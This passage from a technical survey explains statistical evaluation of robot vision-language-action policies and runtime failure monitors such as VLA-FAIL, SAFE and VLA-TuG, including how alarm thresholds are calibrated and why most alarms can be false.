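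With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, $X$ grows by half when only condition 1 succeeds, halves when only condition 0 succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss would be enough to stop, and one loss would raise the number of wins needed to ten. If condition 1 isn't better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded results for two policies on five real-robot tasks. With partial credit for completed steps, N-SCORE would have needed 286 rollouts instead of the 500 in the original study. On five simulated tasks, it would have needed 598 instead of 2,000. WSR, an older sequential method, would have needed only 260 on the real robot, so the reduction comes mostly from stopping early and giving partial credit rather than from N-SCORE itself.

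Comparing policies on partial credit is different from comparing them on full success, though. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE detected a difference in progress after 29 rollouts per policy, while none of the methods detected a difference in full success within 50. For safety, a tester may care more about a single failure, such as a spilled mug, than about average progress.

Snyder and colleagues say the method could also be used to test a single policy under distribution shift, which would suit the tablecloth test, but their experiments compare different policies. The guarantee also requires that rollouts be independent and that the mix of situations stay the same.

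### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated rollouts are cheap, but the simulator may make the robot look better or worse than it is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks how a tester can add many simulated trials to a few real ones and still get a valid interval for real performance. MetaFine, an evaluation framework from a different paper also titled *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), uses an estimator that corrects the simulated average with paired trials, in which the same scenes run both in simulation and on the robot:

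$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulation only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from pairs}} .$$

Here $f$ is the simulated result and $Y$ the real one. Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 41 times in reality. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 82%.

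How much precision this adds depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes will fail. Suppose the simulated and real results differ in seven of the 50 pairs, with the simulator predicting success in six scenes where the robot fails and failure in one where it succeeds. The standard error is then 5.2 percentage points, barely better than the 5.4 points from the 50 real trials alone. If the results differ in only one pair and the robot succeeds in 45 of the real trials, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the real trials alone. A simulator with the right average success rate can still add almost no precision if its failures occur in different scenes from the real robot's.

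*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted results more cautiously. It ranks several policies and uses predictions only to decide how to divide the permitted error among the comparisons. The final ranking depends on real trials, so bad predictions can waste trials but can't invalidate the error guarantee. On a towel-folding task, a video world model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance, and AnyRank needed 195 real trials with them and 204 without. In another comparison the correlation was only 0.05, and AnyRank needed about as many trials with predictions as without.

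The number of real trials still limits how well similar policies can be compared. After 5,106 evaluations of seven policies on real robots, AnyRank couldn't separate the top five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.403 to 0.459.

### Uncertainty metrics and the quality of a success

A tester could learn more from each rollout by measuring how well the robot performed the task, not just whether it succeeded. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA in 500 simulated scenes for each of four tasks. Two engineers rated all 908 successful rollouts as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. A high-quality pick-up, for example, was direct, with no hesitation or drops.

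Success rates were a poor guide to quality. π0 picked up the object in 161 scenes and SpatialVLA in 191, but only 51 of π0's successes were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. The engineers also found false successes, such as trials in which the object was already in its target position at the start. For OpenVLA, false successes outnumbered real ones on both placing tasks, by 10 to 9 and 13 to 6. A tester should therefore check that the success condition is false before the robot moves.

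Valle and colleagues tested eight uncertainty metrics. Some use the probabilities of the network's output tokens. For π0, whose action head has no such probabilities, these tokens come from the vision-language backbone. Other metrics measure how unsteady the robot's commands are. Action velocity instability, for example, averages

$$|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}|$$

over all the numbers in the action. Commands of 1, 2 and 3 cm give 0, while commands of 1, 2 and 1 cm give 2.

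The table shows rank correlations with the engineers' ratings. A positive value means that lower measured uncertainty goes with higher quality, and Valle and colleagues count values of about 0.30 or more as at least moderate:

| Task | π0, token probability | π0, velocity instability | SpatialVLA, token probability | SpatialVLA, velocity instability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
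| Move near | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Put in | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Put on | −0.66 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Valle and colleagues recommend velocity instability and a similar metric for acceleration, and state that both had moderate to strong correlations in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and task. Their results table supports only seven, one of which is based on six successful rollouts. Some agreement with the ratings would also be expected whether or not the policy was uncertain, because the rating instructions mention smooth movement and hesitation, and the metrics measure jerky commands.

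The token metric can rate successes as more uncertain than failures. When π0 stacked objects ("put on"), a randomly chosen high-quality success looked more uncertain than a randomly chosen failure 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.20 for detecting failures). Some complete failures also looked like excellent performances, because a robot that never moves has perfectly steady commands.

On the "move near" task, the engineers rated some successful runs low because the object ended up in the wrong orientation, which could spill an open bottle. Excluding these runs raised the correlation between π0's velocity instability and the engineers' ratings from 0.13 to 0.66. The metric therefore tracked how smoothly the robot moved but did not detect an error that could matter for safety.

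Valle and colleagues also ran four copies of each policy on the same input and measured the spread of their outputs. In half of the 12 combinations, the copies always gave identical actions, so there was no spread to correlate with quality. Valle and colleagues advise against this metric, which also added one to three seconds to every step. These metrics are probably most useful to testers for choosing which successful rollouts to watch on video, but they can't replace a check for spills or collisions.

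### What the 2026 assurance agendas ask for

Statistical tests measure how a policy behaves in the scenes that a tester sampled. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a property holds for every case covered by a mathematical model. Two research agendas from 2026 propose combining these approaches.

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, ask testers to measure test coverage by objects, positions, interactions and conditions. An older measure, the share of a network's units that a test activates, correlates only weakly with finding defects. They also suggest using language models to turn written requirements into test scenes, with checks to remove physically impossible ones.

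Testing a combination of conditions once is enough to cover it, but not to show that the robot is safe under it. If the robot succeeds in its only trial with a guest at the counter and steam on the lens, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that combination is still 95%.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call for recording each failure together with the scene, the uncertainty and the preceding events, and for running extra tests near known safety limits. These tests can also help set alarm thresholds for use during operation, but the paper stresses that such thresholds are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

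Both agendas describe verifying an entire robot that contains a large neural network as impractical. "Do not harm humans" is too vague to prove, and a statement about individual pixels has little to do with harm. The agendas propose dividing the robot into parts with explicit assumptions and guarantees. For the mug robot, one part might guarantee that its estimate of the bottle's position is within 2 cm of the true position. An engineer could then try to prove that, as long as this guarantee holds, the controller never makes the robot hit the bottle.

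If the guarantee allows the estimate to be wrong by more than 2 cm in up to 1% of attempts, the proof can't rule out a collision in those attempts. The 1% figure would come from tests, so it would apply only to the tested mix of kitchens.

Parts of this approach have precedents. The October agenda cites a proof of safety properties for an emergency braking system with a learned controller. The proof relies on a calculation of every state the system could reach, but it covers only a model of the vehicle and a specified range of starting conditions. Neither agenda reports new experiments or presents a VLA policy that has gone through the complete process.

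The proposed division also doesn't fit many current VLA policies. Zheng and colleagues want foundation models to help build an explicit description of the scene, without controlling the robot directly. But π0.5 controls the robot directly, and it has no explicit map of bottles and people that an engineer could check. Developers would have to redesign the robot or add a separate safety controller with its own sensors.

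Even an explicit map can be wrong. If it leaves out a person, the arm can hit her although every later calculation is logically correct. Zheng and colleagues list this gap between the world and its description among the open problems. Others are turning informal wishes into precise requirements and combining proofs, test statistics and simulation results into one claim about the whole robot. Until someone solves these problems, a proof about one component can't replace tests of the complete robot in the kitchens where people will use it.

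## Monitors during operation: which failures they catch and miss

Tests before deployment can estimate how often the kitchen robot drops a mug, but not whether it is about to drop the one it is holding. A runtime monitor has to predict that from a single unfinished rollout, early enough for the robot to stop.

Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use. The table starts with signals available outside the policy and ends with those that require the policy's internal features or a record of its failures. The middle column is inferred from how each signal arises, because none of the studies below sorted failures by kind of uncertainty.

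| Signal | Uncertainty it can register | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | Any kind that makes the arm hesitate | A smooth movement to the wrong place |
| Spread of sampled actions | Mainly aleatoric | The same wrong action in every sample |
| Disagreement between successive chunks | Aleatoric or epistemic, if the policy keeps changing its plan | A wrong plan that the policy keeps to |
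| Distance from the training data | Distributional | A slip in a familiar scene |
| Resemblance to recorded failures | Any kind that preceded the recorded failures | A failure unlike the recorded ones |

Some monitors described earlier use other signals. VFD and PFD compare several versions of a policy, and UNISafe checks the predicted consequences of an action.

### Reversals, jerk and speed

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested monitors that use only the commands sent to the motors. He compared three simulated policies that generate actions in different ways. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of discrete actions, ACT outputs continuous chunks, and Diffusion Policy produces its actions by removing noise. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy did the Push-T task, and ACT transferred a cube with two arms. The table shows how well three measures predicted task failure, as AUROC:

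| Measure over the whole rollout | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Frequent reversals were a sign of failure in all three policies. Jerk was a reliable sign of failure only for VQ-BeT, which can jump from one discrete action to another. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, and its failures tended to be smooth movements that stalled. A developer who replaces a policy's action head may therefore also have to replace its monitor.

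Speed violations did not help detect failures with ACT or Diffusion Policy. With Diffusion Policy, successful rollouts had slightly more speed violations than failed ones, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements.

These results come from 50 to 100 rollouts per policy. ACT did a different task from the other two, so its intermediate value for jerk could come from the task rather than the way it generates actions. All three policies are small, and Gupta didn't test OpenVLA or π0. Because the measures cover whole rollouts, some of the reversals may come from an arm that keeps fumbling after it has failed.

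### Changes of plan and unfamiliar features

FIPER (Römer and colleagues, 2025) combines action-chunk entropy (ACE) with random network distillation (RND), which detects unfamiliar observations. It needs no recorded failures, but it has to sample several action chunks at every step. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that computing ACE with 32 samples was too slow to control a robot in real time.

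Their own monitor, VLA-FAIL, also combines two scores but adds only one to three milliseconds to each prediction. The first score, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares plans that the policy has already made. Suppose the policy predicts 20 actions and the robot carries out ten before the policy predicts the next 20. The ten unused actions of the old chunk cover the same period as the first ten of the new one. For a chunk of $H$ actions, of which the robot carries out $R$, the raw score is

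$$\hat s = \frac{1}{D\,(H-R)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \big| a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d} \big| ,$$

where $a$ is the planned position of the hand in each of $D = 3$ directions, and $v_d$ is the distance between the furthest positions that the new plan reaches in direction $d$ during the overlap. Dividing by $v_d$ makes a 5 mm disagreement during a 1 cm movement count as much as a 5 cm disagreement during a 10 cm movement. A minimum value for $v_d$ prevents the score from exploding when the arm is nearly still.

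A single change of plan can be harmless, so VLA-FAIL smooths the score. At each prediction, it adds 10% of the new raw score to 90% of the previous smoothed score. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.1 after one prediction and 0.65 after ten. An arm that keeps switching between the left and right of the bottle would therefore cause an alarm, but one that picks a side and stays with it would not. ACE would register the initial choice in both cases.

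The second score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), measures how far the policy's features are from those in its fine-tuning data. A flow-matching policy's features also depend on the random noise it starts from, so LLMD uses the same noise sample for every observation. It computes a separate distance for each position in the action chunk and takes the largest. When Seligmann and colleagues used a single mean and covariance matrix for all positions instead, detection got worse in their real-robot tests.

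VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real-robot tasks, including some rollouts with altered objects or positions. The table shows how it performed with π0.5 on five of them, in per cent. (For the sixth task, the published values are identical for both policies, probably by mistake.)

| Task | Failures caught by ACC | By LLMD | By either | By ACE | Successes that triggered either |
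|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks | 82 | 3 | 82 | 29 | 14 |
| Drawer | 50 | 61 | 69 | 13 | 33 |
| Kitchen | 89 | 1 | 89 | 82 | 12 |
| Stack T | 35 | 53 | 66 | 30 | 0 |
| Mixer | 17 | 24 | 33 | 77 | 0 |

ACC and LLMD often caught different failures. Seligmann and colleagues report that ACC works well when an unfamiliar scene makes the arm move jerkily, and that LLMD works well when the policy repeats the same attempt or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene.

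VLA-FAIL did worst on Mixer, the task chosen to test whether the policy follows instructions. ACE caught more than twice as many failures there, perhaps because the policy's samples called for different actions but the policy kept to one plan once it had started. A faster monitor may therefore miss information that sampling would provide.

### Learning from recorded failures

Unlike FIPER and VLA-FAIL, *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, learns what failures look like. It trains a small network on a policy's last-layer features from both successful and failed rollouts. One version is an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier steps, while the other scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The aim is to learn signs of failure that different tasks share, so that the monitor also works on tasks it wasn't trained on.

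Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. On unseen tasks in simulation, the SAFE variant that adds up scores averaged an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best distance score. They also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real arm, and the same variant did best there too.

On OpenVLA and π0-FAST, scores based on the policy's own token probabilities averaged 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. This suggests that a VLA policy's confidence predicts its success poorly, but the comparison takes the highest score at any single step, which works badly for OpenVLA. The windowed entropy score of Tang and colleagues reached about 0.70 on LIBERO-10, and SAFE reached 0.73 on the same suite in its own tests, so the real gap may be fairly small.

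SAFE is trained with every step of a failed rollout labelled as a failure, including the steps before anything has gone wrong and those long afterwards. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that the later steps teach a monitor to recognise a task that has already failed. They trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the steps up to each failure. To find those steps, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, label the time and type of each failure from video.

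They evaluated the monitors on features from π0.5 and another VLA policy, GR00T-N1.7, and counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. Their score is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that raises alarms at random at the start of rollouts scores 20. The table shows results for GR00T on tasks the monitors had not trained on. The first three rows come from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark.

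| What was new | VLA-TuG | SAFE with memory | SAFE with added scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The task | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| The combination of skill, object and place | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| The skill, such as pushing a button | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| The task, on a real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG has a clear lead only on new skills. Most of that lead seems to come from the labels, because the same network trained on all steps of failed rollouts scored 21.6 on new skills. On the real arm, all three monitors scored close to 20, the score for random guessing, and SAFE with memory overtook VLA-TuG when Podolinsky and colleagues moved the failure times one second later.

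VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. With rare types merged and each remaining type weighted equally, its first guess was right for 20–26% of failures on unseen LIBERO-X tasks (14% by chance), and its top three guesses included the right type for 56–60% (43% by chance). A robot that always acted on the first guess would therefore usually respond to the wrong type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the most dangerous of the top three instead.

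The type of failure doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is behind it. A missed grasp can come from a random slip or from a two-handled mug that appeared in few demonstrations, and only the second is a reason to collect more demonstrations.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Conformal methods set one from successful rollouts. For 50 successes and a false-alarm target of 10%, the simplest version works as follows:

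1. Record 50 successful rollouts that the monitor didn't train on.
2. Find the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort the 50 values from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply 51 (the 50 rollouts plus the next one) by 0.9 and round up, which gives 46.
5. Use the 46th-lowest value as the threshold.

Suppose the robot completes another successful rollout under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

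That 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts a developer might record. A particular set can give a threshold so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. This happens 43% of the time, whenever four or fewer of the 50 scores fall in the top 10% of scores for all possible successes. When Podolinsky and colleagues set thresholds this way, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks met its target in only 57–71% of their runs. That is roughly what we would expect from a method that controls only the average, and they warn that such thresholds can give a false sense of safety.

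Small calibration sets also make the threshold sensitive to outliers. With 20 successes and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, so one success with an unusually high score can make the monitor miss most failures. Seligmann and colleagues used these numbers and attribute some of their low detection rates to such outliers. With 18 or fewer successes, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

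Using two scores also raises the number of false alarms. If ACC and LLMD each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. On the drawer task it was 33%, because each score's own false-alarm rate was well above its target.

Some scores normally rise during a rollout, so a constant threshold may be too strict late in the task or too loose early on. SAFE therefore varies its threshold over time, based on the average and spread of successful rollouts' scores at each moment. Seligmann and colleagues kept their thresholds constant because some tasks varied too much in duration for this method.

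None of these thresholds limits the number of missed failures, because the calibration set contains only successes. A monitor that scored every rollout at random could still have a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 10%, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

The guarantee also requires new successes to resemble the old ones. In an unfamiliar kitchen, even successful rollouts may have unusual features and high scores. Podolinsky and colleagues saw this on tasks new to the monitor. Thresholds with a 15% target flagged an average of 26% of successes, and those with a 30% target flagged 57%.

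### Limiting missed failures as well

To limit both kinds of error, Podolinsky and colleagues also use recorded failures for calibration. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must detect in time. The Learn-then-Test method then checks 181 possible thresholds and accepts one only if the calibration results would be very unlikely had either true rate missed its target. Across all 181, the chance of accepting any threshold that misses a target is at most 10%.

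This is much stricter than the simple conformal rule. The method runs 40 searches through the thresholds and divides the permitted 10% error probability among them, which leaves 0.25% for each search. Suppose there are 80 successful calibration rollouts and the false-alarm target is 10%. A threshold that triggers one false alarm among them can pass, because a true rate of 10% would produce one or none only 0.22% of the time. A threshold that triggers two can't pass, whereas the simple rule would allow about seven.

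If no threshold passes, the method doesn't return one. The table shows results from 14 LIBERO-X runs. The last three columns give the share of runs in which the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks met its target:

| False-alarm target | Runs with an accepted threshold | Learn-then-Test | Simple conformal rule | SAFE's time-varying rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
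| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues overstate the advantage of Learn-then-Test when they summarise this as validity in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods. The 86% is six of the seven runs in which Learn-then-Test accepted a threshold, and it excludes the seven in which it didn't. The other methods returned a threshold in all 14 runs, and their reported results include 29%, 36% and 50%, which exceed the stated maximum of 21%.

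The accepted thresholds also hold up better partly because they are higher. With a target of 15%, they flagged an average of 10% of successes on unseen tasks and caught 27% of failures in time, while the simple rule flagged 26% and caught 51%. At this target, the accepted thresholds guaranteed only that the monitor would catch at least 15% of failures in time on familiar tasks.

Returning no threshold is still useful, because the developer learns before deployment that the monitor or the calibration data aren't good enough for the chosen targets. With the simple rule, the developer would get a number anyway.

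### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a reliable mug robot fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and its monitor detects 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The monitor catches 16 of the 20 failures but also raises an alarm in 98 of the 980 successful rollouts, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, correspond to failures.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, the probability that an alarm is real is

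$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}} ,$$

where TPR is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and FPR is the share of successes that do. The following values show how strongly the result depends on $\pi$ and the false-alarm rate, with 80% of failures detected in every row:

| Share of rollouts that fail | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
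|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a monitor can have the same AUROC in every row. Studies of monitors also tend to include many failures, because researchers need them for training and testing. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, 58% of rollouts failed. With a false-alarm target of 20% and a detection target of 35%, they could guarantee that at least 71% of alarms were real. With the same targets, that guarantee would fall to 3.4% for a robot that fails in 2% of rollouts.

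Results from Seligmann and colleagues show the same effect. On the LIBERO-Object tasks of LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA failed in 37% of rollouts, and 88% of VLA-FAIL's alarms were correct. The more reliable π0.5 failed in 12% of rollouts, and only 48% of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rates were fairly similar, at about 7% for X-VLA and 11% for π0.5.

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If the robot only slows down for two seconds, 98 false alarms in 1,000 rollouts may be acceptable, but if it abandons the task each time, the owner will probably switch the monitor off. A slower second check could filter the alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and rejected 80% of the false ones, about 14 real and 20 false alarms would remain, so 42% would be real. But the second check can't catch the four failures that never triggered an alarm.

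Even a correct alarm doesn't guarantee that the robot will recover. Podolinsky and colleagues paused the policy after some alarms and moved the arm or its wrist camera towards the right place. In their examples, the robot then put a bowl in the correct compartment and grasped a toy mushroom. These demonstrations didn't measure how often such corrections worked.

### Confident stops and ignored instructions

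Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction or stops. For example, if the owner asks for a spoon, the robot might smoothly deliver the mug because it has memorised that movement. Successive chunks agree, so ACC stays low. If the features barely depend on the instruction, LLMD can stay low too. Measuring the motor commands wouldn't help, because the same movement would be correct if the owner had asked for the mug.

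A monitor trained on failures could catch this error if its training data included similar cases and the policy's features still distinguished the two instructions. "Wrong object" was the most common type of failure in the LIBERO-X data, at 37%. But if the policy's features no longer distinguish "mug" from "spoon", SAFE and VLA-TuG can't recover the difference.

Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model as a semantic monitor. Every few seconds, a program could send it the instruction and recent images and ask whether the robot is holding the requested object and has made progress on the task. Sentinel, an earlier monitor they cite, combines questions about video with a measure of disagreement between action chunks.

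A vision-language model used as a monitor can't determine which of two mugs an ambiguous instruction refers to. It may also share blind spots with the policy, since most VLA policies are built on a vision-language model. The system by Izzo and colleagues needed 1.6 seconds when it prompted such a model, which is fine for a robot that has stopped but too slow for an arm about to hit someone.

A timer alone can't distinguish a robot that has stalled from one that has stopped because it finished the task. To check whether the task is complete, the program would still need the vision-language model or a sensor that detects a mug by the sink. Gupta's detector for stalled movement had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.53, close to chance, although he notes that Push-T may not cause many failures of this type.

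### Detecting task failure and detecting harm

SAFE and VLA-TuG are trained on labels that record whether the robot completed its task. If the arm carries hot coffee close behind a guest and then delivers the mug, the whole rollout is labeled a success, and the monitor is trained to give such rollouts low scores. If the developers also use these rollouts for conformal calibration, a high score in one of them can raise the alarm threshold.

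In the tests of OpenVLA-OFT by Lyu and colleagues, a perfect detector of task failures would have missed some of the safety violations. Only 29% of its alarms would have involved a violation, because the robot often failed at the task without breaking a safety limit.

The failure types in VLA-TuG have the same limitation. They include knocking over or dropping an object, but not burning a person or coming too close to one. A developer could add the missing types and label every rollout for harm, including the successful ones. The monitor would then need examples of harmful behaviour, which developers would have to create in simulation or with dummies.

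Enforcing physical limits requires no such examples. A sensor can measure the distance between the arm and a person, and a program can stop the arm if it gets too close, even when the policy has high confidence in its action. Speed limits work the same way. In Gupta's results, speed violations predict task failure poorly, but an arm moving too fast near someone's face is dangerous even if it completes the task.

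Enforcing a limit may also interfere with the task. When Gupta's program kept commands within preset position and speed limits, success rates fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops was statistically significant, but ACT had only 50 rollouts in each condition, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of several percentage points. Gupta set separate limits for each task, but they didn't change with the situation during a task. The same speed can be safe with an empty mug and dangerous with a full one, and a program with a single speed limit can't distinguish between the two.
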